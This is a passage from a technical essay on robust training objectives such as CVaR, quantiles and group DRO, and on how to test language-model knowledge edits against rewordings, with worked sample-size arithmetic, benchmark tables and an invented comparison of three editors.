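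The difficulty comes from the sharp threshold at $s$. Raman and colleagues show that ordinary training works for every class with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a class's complexity) if the loss changes gradually with the share of perturbations that fail. CVaR meets this condition when losses count errors, because if a share $p$ of perturbations fail, it equals $p/s$, capped at 1. CVaR therefore has a learning guarantee that the quantile lacks, although the guarantee weakens as $s$ shrinks.

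Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found another fault in the quantile objective. A classifier can get an input wrong and incur no loss on it if it gets most of the nearby points right. They fix this by also counting an error whenever the classifier gets the original input wrong. With the same fault, an edited model could still complete "The chief executive of Orvane is" with the predecessor's name while nearly all the rewordings worked. An editor should therefore keep the loss on the edit prompt as a separate term.

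### The CIFAR-10 results

The table shows results from Robey and colleagues (2022) as percentages. The attack is projected gradient ascent (PGD), and PGD training is adversarial training that uses the same kind of search. The fourth column is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Clean | Random perturbations | Under attack | Correct on 99% of perturbations |
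|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 76.46 |
| PGD training | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

The proposed method kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and did best on random perturbations. Under attack it did slightly worse than standard training, so almost every image still had a nearby perturbation that changed the answer. In the paper's ablation, lowering $s$ raised accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

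The 99% score also rises with clean accuracy, because an image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation will rarely count as a success. PGD training scored 82.32%, which is about 97.6% of its clean accuracy. The proposed method's score is about 94.4% of its clean accuracy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues make this point in PRBench. They regard the inclusion of misclassified images as a likely inconsistency in Robey and colleagues' code, and count only images that each network classifies correctly. The next table shows their rerun on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. The third column is the product of the first two, and includes the misclassified images again. The fourth is the average success on correctly classified images under random noise four times as large as in training.

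| Training | Clean (%) | Robust to 99%, of correct images (%) | Robust to 99%, of all images (%) | Larger noise (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 47.07 | 3 |
| Random noise, average loss | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 68.27 | 61 |
| PGD training | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 94.85 | 30 |

PGD training is clearly the best method when counting only images that the network gets right. When counting all images, the best is plain training on random noise, with one draw per image and no emphasis on the tail. Its 89.4% is close to the 88.55% that Robey and colleagues reported for their method, as one would expect if their chosen $s$ had turned CVaR into an average. CVaR does worse than random noise on every measure in the table and takes twenty times as long. The claim that it needs much less computation than adversarial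 training also doesn't hold in this rerun.

The two scores measure different things, so calling the change of denominator a correction goes too far. Someone who relies on the classifier cares about all the images, while someone studying how much protection the training adds would look only at the images the classifier gets right. The same choice arises in scoring edits. An editor that fails on half its edits can still look robust if the score covers only the edits that worked on the original prompt.

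The strongest result for worst-case training is in the fourth column, where PGD training held up far better under noise larger than any seen in training. In PRBench, which includes 229 models on seven datasets, adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random noise, while methods aimed at random noise gave little protection against attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be limited practical need for methods aimed at random noise. That seems reasonable if robustness to noise is the only goal, but the loss of about ten points of clean accuracy is still a real drawback.

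### Giving extreme cases less weight

The newest method goes the other way. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir generate adversarial examples with a noisy search and then give the ones with the highest losses less weight:

$$w_i\propto e^{-\beta\ell_i},\qquad\beta>0.$$

These are the weights of a tilted loss with negative $t$. They derive the method from a lower bound on the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer correct. The bound contains a KL divergence, an entropy and a normalising constant, but these cancel when written out, leaving

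$$1-\frac{\text{expected loss under random perturbations}}{\text{smallest loss at which the classifier errs}}.$$

This is Markov's inequality again. Maximising it means minimising the average loss, so despite the adversarial examples, the theory supports an average-case objective.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the method scored 80.62% under the largest random perturbations, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. Under attack, it scored 32.53%, compared with 45.80% for PGD training. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 82.44% and 82.00%.

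The weights probably explain little of this. The paper gives $\beta=0.001$ as an example value, with which two examples whose losses differ by 5 get weights that differ by only 0.5%. Without the weights, the method still scored 79.81% under the largest random perturbations, so most of the gain over PGD training comes from the noisy search. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowered the score by 3.1 points with one network and made no real difference with another.

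For edits, giving hard cases less weight would make sense if some training prompts had the wrong target. An out-of-scope prompt with "Lena Marsh" as its target would keep a high loss, and a negative tilt would limit the harm. But a correct prompt that the edit can't yet handle also has a high loss, so the tilt would reduce its weight too.

### From image classifiers to edits

Editors A and B score the same under these formulas whether the losses come from images or prompts. The formulas' faults also apply to both. In an edited language model, for example, a 5% quantile will miss a failure on 2% of phrasings, and it can miss a failure on the edit prompt itself.

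The experimental results are a less reliable guide to model editing. The ten-point loss in clean accuracy comes from training a whole network to resist tiny changes to every image. An editor makes a small change to a model that already works, and the perturbations it has to handle are mostly rewordings. The loss could be much smaller in editing, or could appear in locality, which these experiments don't measure.

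It is also untested whether worst-case training would make an edit robust to ordinary rewording, as it made image models robust to random noise. The image result depends on the worst-case and random perturbations lying in the same small ball. But the hardest phrasing of a prompt may have little in common with the typical one, and learning to resist an expression of doubt may not help a model answer a fill-in-the-blank question.

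A quantile can also be applied to groups of prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes a method that minimises a quantile of the risk across domains, meaning different sources of data. An editor could treat short questions, long conversations and expressions of doubt as domains. With only three equally weighted groups, however, any tail share below one third selects the worst group, so the objective reduces to group DRO.

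CVaR and the tilted loss also differ once the editor has fitted its few prompts and all the losses are low. The tilted loss with $t=1$ is then practically the mean. With six phrasings and a tail share of one sixth, CVaR still puts all its weight on the worst phrasing, because its weights depend on the order of the losses and not on their size. But the gradient at such a low loss is usually small, so the extra weight may change little.

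## Testing an edit and choosing an objective

Even the strictest objective misses failures on phrasings that nobody tested, so the choice of test prompts matters at least as much as the scoring formula. Evaluators should choose the prompts before they see how the edited model behaves.

### Before making the edit

Before testing the edit, the evaluator writes down the perturbation family, its groups and the correct answer to each prompt. For the Orvane edit, the groups might be short questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, long conversations and expressions of doubt. Someone who chooses the groups after seeing the results can hide failures by spreading them across several groups, or exaggerate them by making a group out of a few prompts that failed by chance.

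Language can define useful groups that are easy to overlook. *CLM-Bench* (2026) found that Chinese and English edits often fail to carry over to the other language, whichever layer the editor changes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) recommends testing edits in every language people will use with the model. Subject matter can also define such groups in a large batch of edits. Luo and colleagues found that facts about history were harder to update than facts about biology, economics or physics.

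Each group also needs enough prompts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tests edits against doubt with the two prompts that Ma and colleagues used. The harsher one states the old fact and then adds an apology, on the model's behalf, for having said otherwise. An edit that fails on these prompts is clearly fragile, but one that passes may still fail when users express doubt in other ways.

The evaluator then holds out whole kinds of prompt. If the editor trains on ten short questions, an eleventh short question is a weak test. A better test uses prompts that express doubt, with all such prompts kept out of both training and the tuning of the layer and step size. Negated questions and fact checks can also be held out, as can the test in *ThinkEval* (2025), which checks whether a chain of reasoning still leads the model to the old fact.

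Fact checks need false statements as a control, because a model can pass checks made only of true statements by answering "true" most of the time. This may have happened on MQuAKE, one dataset in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, where Qwen2.5-7B edited with a method called EMMET passed 74.1% of the fact checks but gave the new answer on only 38.2% of direct prompts. Pairing each true statement with a false one, such as "The chief executive of Orvane is Piet Halloran", would reveal the problem.

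Finally, what counts as a pass has to be fixed in advance. *KLOD* (2026) measures the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. If "Lena Marsh" is two tokens and the model gets only the first right, it scores 50%. *Moir* (2026) notes that scores of this kind give partial credit. *SUIT* (2025) counts a pass only if every token of the answer is the model's top choice, because an edit is useful only if it appears in the text the model generates.

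*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* uses an even stricter rule, which requires the output to contain the new answer and never the old one. With 1,000 edits, MEND and IKE passed 0% to 1% of the time. Output length also matters. After text related to the old answer, MEMIT passed 86.5% of the time when the researchers checked ten tokens and 72.7% when they checked fifty. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but a longer output gives the model more room to return to the old answer.

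### How many phrasings to test

If the evaluator can list the whole family, scoring the edit on every member gives the exact answer. Otherwise the test uses a sample, and a small sample easily misses rare failures. Suppose the Orvane edit fails on 2% of phrasings. The chance that ten random phrasings all pass is

$$0.98^{10}\approx 0.82,$$

so a test of this size misses the problem about four times in five. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of phrasings $n$ must satisfy $0.98^n\le 0.05$, which gives

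$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.98}\approx 148.3,$$

or 149 phrasings.

The same formula also bounds the failure rate when all $n$ random phrasings pass. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the rate is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. At this confidence level, ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%, and it takes 149 to rule out rates above 2%.

This arithmetic assumes independent draws from the prompts that people will send. If a language model writes 150 rewordings of ten templates, and the edit tends to pass or fail on all rewordings of a template together, the sample provides little more information than ten prompts. Each group also needs its own sample, so ruling out a 2% failure rate in each of three groups takes 447 prompts for one edit and 447,000 for a thousand edits.

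With a large batch, thoroughly testing a random sample of the edits saves compute. A few prompts per edit may give a good average over the batch, but they provide little information about any one edit, and edits can differ a lot. In *EAMET* (2025), MEMIT's accuracy on DeepSeek-7B fell by about 15% when 50 tokens of other text came before the prompt, and some edits were much more sensitive to such text than others.

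### Searching for bad phrasings

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so the next step is to search for them deliberately. The evaluator might have a language model write awkward rewordings, keep the ones with the highest loss, vary those and repeat. As with gradient ascent in a ball, the highest loss found is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a weak search makes an edit look safer than it is.

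The tests in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* show how much the search for difficult contexts can affect an edit's measured success. MEMIT succeeded 87.4% of the time when the user's turn contained random text before the edit prompt, but only 73.9% of the time when the text was built around words related to the old answer. In another test, rare related words lowered success from 90.9% to 72.7%, while common ones lowered it only to 88.0%.

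*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared weak and strong searches in ordinary question answering, without any model edits. A small model was trained to paraphrase questions so that they kept their meaning but led another model to answer wrongly. The paraphrases were tested on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. One paraphrase per question caused errors on 34% of the questions when the small model was untrained and 55% when it was trained. With five attempts per question, the rates were 74% and 87%.

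Some of that improvement came from the trained writer preserving the original meaning more often. Yu and colleagues counted a failure only if another model judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original, and 87% of the trained writer's paraphrases passed that check, against 65% of the untrained writer's. Among valid paraphrases, the error rate rose from about 53% with the untrained writer to about 63% with the trained one. Tests of edits need the same check, because a search that rewards wrong answers will readily produce questions about something else. A person should also read at least the worst prompts the search finds.

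It also helps to run the search on an edit known to be weak, such as one trained on a single prompt. If the search finds no failures there, finding none in the real edit is very little evidence that the edit is robust. The evaluator should report the prompts found by search separately from the mean, because their proportions don't match those of the prompts users would send. If the editor then trains on those prompts, the evaluator has to start the search again.

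### After later changes, and outside the scope

The evaluator then repeats the tests, with the same prompts, after any quantisation or fine-tuning the developer plans. If someone might try to erase the edit, the evaluator should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model on the old answer. For each change to the model, the evaluator counts the edits that passed before the change but fail after it.

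The same check is needed after further edits, and it should cover earlier edits as well as the newest ones. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, 2026) attributes part of fine-tuning's poor record as an editing method to training on each fact until it is learned before moving to the next, which lets later edits overwrite earlier ones.

Out-of-scope inputs need equally demanding tests. If we test the Orvane edit with 149 phrasings, long contexts and a search, we should test "Who chairs the board of Orvane?" the same way, looking for an answer that the edit has changed. The context benchmark from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* puts distracting text before the edit prompts but takes its locality prompts from CounterFact. An editor that forces the new answer out in every context will therefore score well on the difficult edit prompts while facing only easy locality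 tests.

### What to report beside the mean

Suppose there are $n$ edits and a set $T$ of tested variants, with $T_g$ the variants in group $g$. Let $a_{i,d}$ be 1 if edit $i$ passes variant $d$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{n|T|}\sum_{i}\sum_{d\in T}a_{i,d},\qquad
\text{all-variants share}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{d\in T}a_{i,d},$$

$$\text{worst-group success}=\min_g\;\frac{1}{n|T_g|}\sum_i\sum_{d\in T_g}a_{i,d}.$$

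The all-variants share can never exceed the worst-group success, which can never exceed the mean. The all-variants share also falls as the number of variants rises, so it can't be interpreted without that number. Out of 1,000 edits that each fail on 2% of phrasings, about 817 would pass all of ten random phrasings, and about 133 would pass all of a hundred.

Unlike a pass count, a quantile or CVaR of the losses shows how bad the failures are. Quantiles and CVaR both need a large sample, since the worst 5% of 20 phrasings is a single phrasing. The report should also give the worst case found, the prompt that produced it, and the number of attempts the search made.

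*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still defines success as an expectation over edits, as most editing papers do.

### When the worst group is bad luck

The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be lower than the truth. Suppose an edit has 20 groups of 20 prompts, and its true success rate is 95% in every group. In any one group, the chance of three or more failures is about 7.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups has three or more is

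$$1-0.9245^{20}\approx 0.79.$$

The worst group will probably score 85% or less, although no group is harder than any other. It has a 27% chance of scoring 80% or less.

For 17 passes out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, which includes the true rate. But with 20 groups, about one of these intervals will miss its true value by chance, so the evaluator should use wider intervals when singling out the worst group.

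The better remedy is to draw a second sample. The evaluator picks the worst group from the first sample, tests 200 new prompts from that group alone, and reports only the second result. If the group's true pass rate is 95%, about 190 prompts will pass, giving an interval of roughly 91% to 98%. If it is 85%, about 170 will pass, giving an interval of roughly 79% to 90%.

Small groups can still provide clear evidence. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) measures how often a reworded mathematical statement still leads to an equivalent formal translation, and gives an interval for each kind of rewording. One kind, with only 14 examples, scored 57.1% with an interval from 28.6% to 78.6%, so it could be among the easiest or the hardest. Another, with 20 examples, scored 5%, and its interval from 0% to 15% is well below the interval from 47.4% to 52.7%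 for the largest group, which had 1,368 examples.

Choosing the best of several editors creates the opposite bias, because the winner's score is partly luck. *Keel* (2026), in which a frontier model repairs a vision-language model by rewriting its weights, handles this fairly well. It compares each candidate edit with the original model on the same 1,000 held-out questions, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. The edit must reduce the share of cut-off answers by more than twice the standard error and also improve accuracy. The final results come from six separate benchmarks.

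### Worst-group results in editing benchmarks

The clearest worst-group results for edits come from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. They took 500 photographs of birds whose habitat, land or water, a model had got wrong, and made an edit to correct each answer. They then tested each edit on another photograph of the same species. The table shows success rates (%) by the bird's habitat and the photograph's background. LiveEdit modifies hidden states. VICE, the paper's own method, stores edits in an external memory and retrieves worked examples.

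| Editor | Mean | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.2 | 60.9 | 80.6 | 98.5 | 94.3 |
| LiveEdit | 83.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 67.7 | 96.2 |
| VICE | 93.4 | 88.7 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 93.7 |

Fine-tuning beats LiveEdit by 1.4 points on the mean and loses by 6.8 points on the worst group. Judging from the percentages, though, the two worst groups contain only about 115 and 130 photographs, so the standard error of the worst-group difference is about 6 points. Either ranking could easily be due to chance. The differences between groups for a single editor are much more certain. LiveEdit is 28.5 points worse on land birds when the background is water, a difference more than six times its standard error.

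Fine-tuning's weakness is odd, because a model that used the background as a shortcut should easily classify water birds on water. One possible reason is that every edit corrected a mistake. If the model's original mistakes came from relying on the background, many of the edits would have paired water backgrounds with the answer "land", and fine-tuning could have learned that pattern instead.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* splits each of its three kinds of context in two, one naming the subject or answer and the other using a related word. With the no-context score, this gives seven scores per editor. The table shows results for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, with means and minimums calculated from those seven scores. CoRE, the paper's own editor, penalises differences between hidden states across contexts. PMET and JEEP are relatives of MEMIT, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.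 The last two columns show locality and general ability, on which the unedited model scored 48.1 and 49.9.

| Editor | Mean of 7 | Lowest of 7 | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 91.1 | 78.0 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| CoRE | 85.3 | 55.4 | 34.8 | 47.6 |
| MEMIT | 80.0 | 46.4 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| FT-M | 68.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 16.6 |
| PMET | 66.8 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| JEEP | 64.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 45.9 |

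MEMIT beats FT-M by 12 points on the mean, but FT-M is 17 points better on the worst kind of context. With 1,000 edits per score, this reversal is far too large to be chance. But it doesn't hold in general, since MEMIT was better on both measures when the edited model was Mistral-7B.

For every editor except FT-M, the hardest context was one that named the old answer. Some of the failures in that context may come from the scoring rule. If the context mentions basketball, an edited model could reply that Michael Jordan plays soccer and used to play basketball, and the test would count that as a failure.

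None of these benchmarks reports the share of edits that succeed on every variant. The nearest equivalent comes from question answering, where Yu and colleagues generated eight paraphrases of each question, kept the valid ones, and counted a question as robustly correct only if the model answered all of them correctly.

### Signs of a misleading score

When the mean is high but the all-variants share is low, the failures are spread over many edits. The two scores can improve at very different rates. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their difficult paraphrases, then tested it on SimpleQuestions with paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy per paraphrase rose only from 21.6% to 26.3%. The share of questions with every paraphrase correct rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share with at least one correct fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The model had mainly become more consistent, and most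 of that change would not have been visible from the mean alone.

If an edit succeeds on trained variants but fails on held-out kinds of variant, this suggests that the editor has fitted the wording of its prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kind will raise the score on trained variants but may not improve the score on held-out kinds. If the held-out kinds are then used in training, the evaluator needs new ones.

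Rising generality with falling locality suggests that the edit is simply spreading. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), running MEMIT three times instead of once raised accuracy on paraphrases from 58.67% to 88.00% and lowered accuracy on out-of-scope prompts from 32.33% to 23.33%. A more lenient locality score fell only from 85% to 84%, so the choice of score can hide the damage. In a more extreme case, EMMET had the best mean and the best worst-group score in the table above, but its low locality and general ability show that the edits had severely damaged the model.

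Locality can also be poor from the start. In *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), ROME's edits to Llama-3-8B succeeded 99.11% of the time, but their locality was 41.72%.

### Choosing among three editors

Suppose three editors, E, F and G, have each made the Orvane edit, and the evaluator tests each edited model on the same 1,000 prompts. The models sample their answers, and the score for each prompt is the probability of a wrong answer. The table shows the invented results in percent.

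| Editor | Short questions (700) | Long conversations (200) | Expressions of doubt (100) | Mean | Worst group | CVaR, 5% tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 3.9 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| F | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 60.8 |
| G | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

E does badly only when the user expresses doubt. F is always wrong on 3% of the prompts in each group and wrong 2% of the time on the rest. G has the same error rate on every prompt. From best to worst, the order is E, F, G by mean error; F, G, E by worst-group error; and G, E, F by CVaR.

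E is the best choice for a company that knows its mix of questions and considers every error equally bad. On 10,000 questions a month, it gives about 390 wrong answers, compared with 494 for F and 1,000 for G. But the company has to know the mix fairly accurately, because F gives fewer wrong answers than E if the share of expressions of doubt rises from 10%, as in this test, to above about 13.6%.

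Changing how much each error counts can also change the answer, even if the mix stays the same. If an error counts three times as much when the user is already doubtful, E's weighted average error rises to 9.9 and F's to 5.9, so the weighted average favours F. On this scale, an ordinary error on every question would score 100.

When the company can't predict the mix of groups, the worst-group score is the better guide. F's error rate stays at 4.9% no matter how many users express doubt, as long as the phrasings within each group stay as common as they were in the test. None of these scores applies if the next change is a new language.

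F is a poor choice for customers who each send the same wording every time. If a hundred other firms built the Orvane question into their software, each with its own template, F would give about three of them a wrong answer every time. G would give all of them a wrong answer one time in ten. If a complete failure for one customer is much worse than occasional errors for everyone, CVaR correctly ranks G above F.

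An adversary is a harder case, because someone who finds one of F's bad prompts can use it repeatedly. That favours the maximum over CVaR, which averages the worst prompt with others. But if the adversary needs only one wrong answer, G isn't safe either, since asking the same question ten times will probably produce one. Making the model always output its most probable answer would help, because E and G would then answer every tested prompt correctly, though F would still fail on 30. The company would still need a strong search for failing prompts before trusting either E or G, because an adversary isn't limited to the 1,000 tested prompts.

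Compute matters less when choosing a score than when training on it. Once the evaluator has the 1,000 probabilities, calculating all three scores takes almost no time. Group DRO adds little to training time, but CVaR increased it twentyfold on image classifiers. That increase may still be acceptable for one important edit that normally takes a minute. For 10,000 edits, it would make more sense to train most of them on an average over varied prompts and reserve CVaR and the long search for the edits whose failure would do the most harm.
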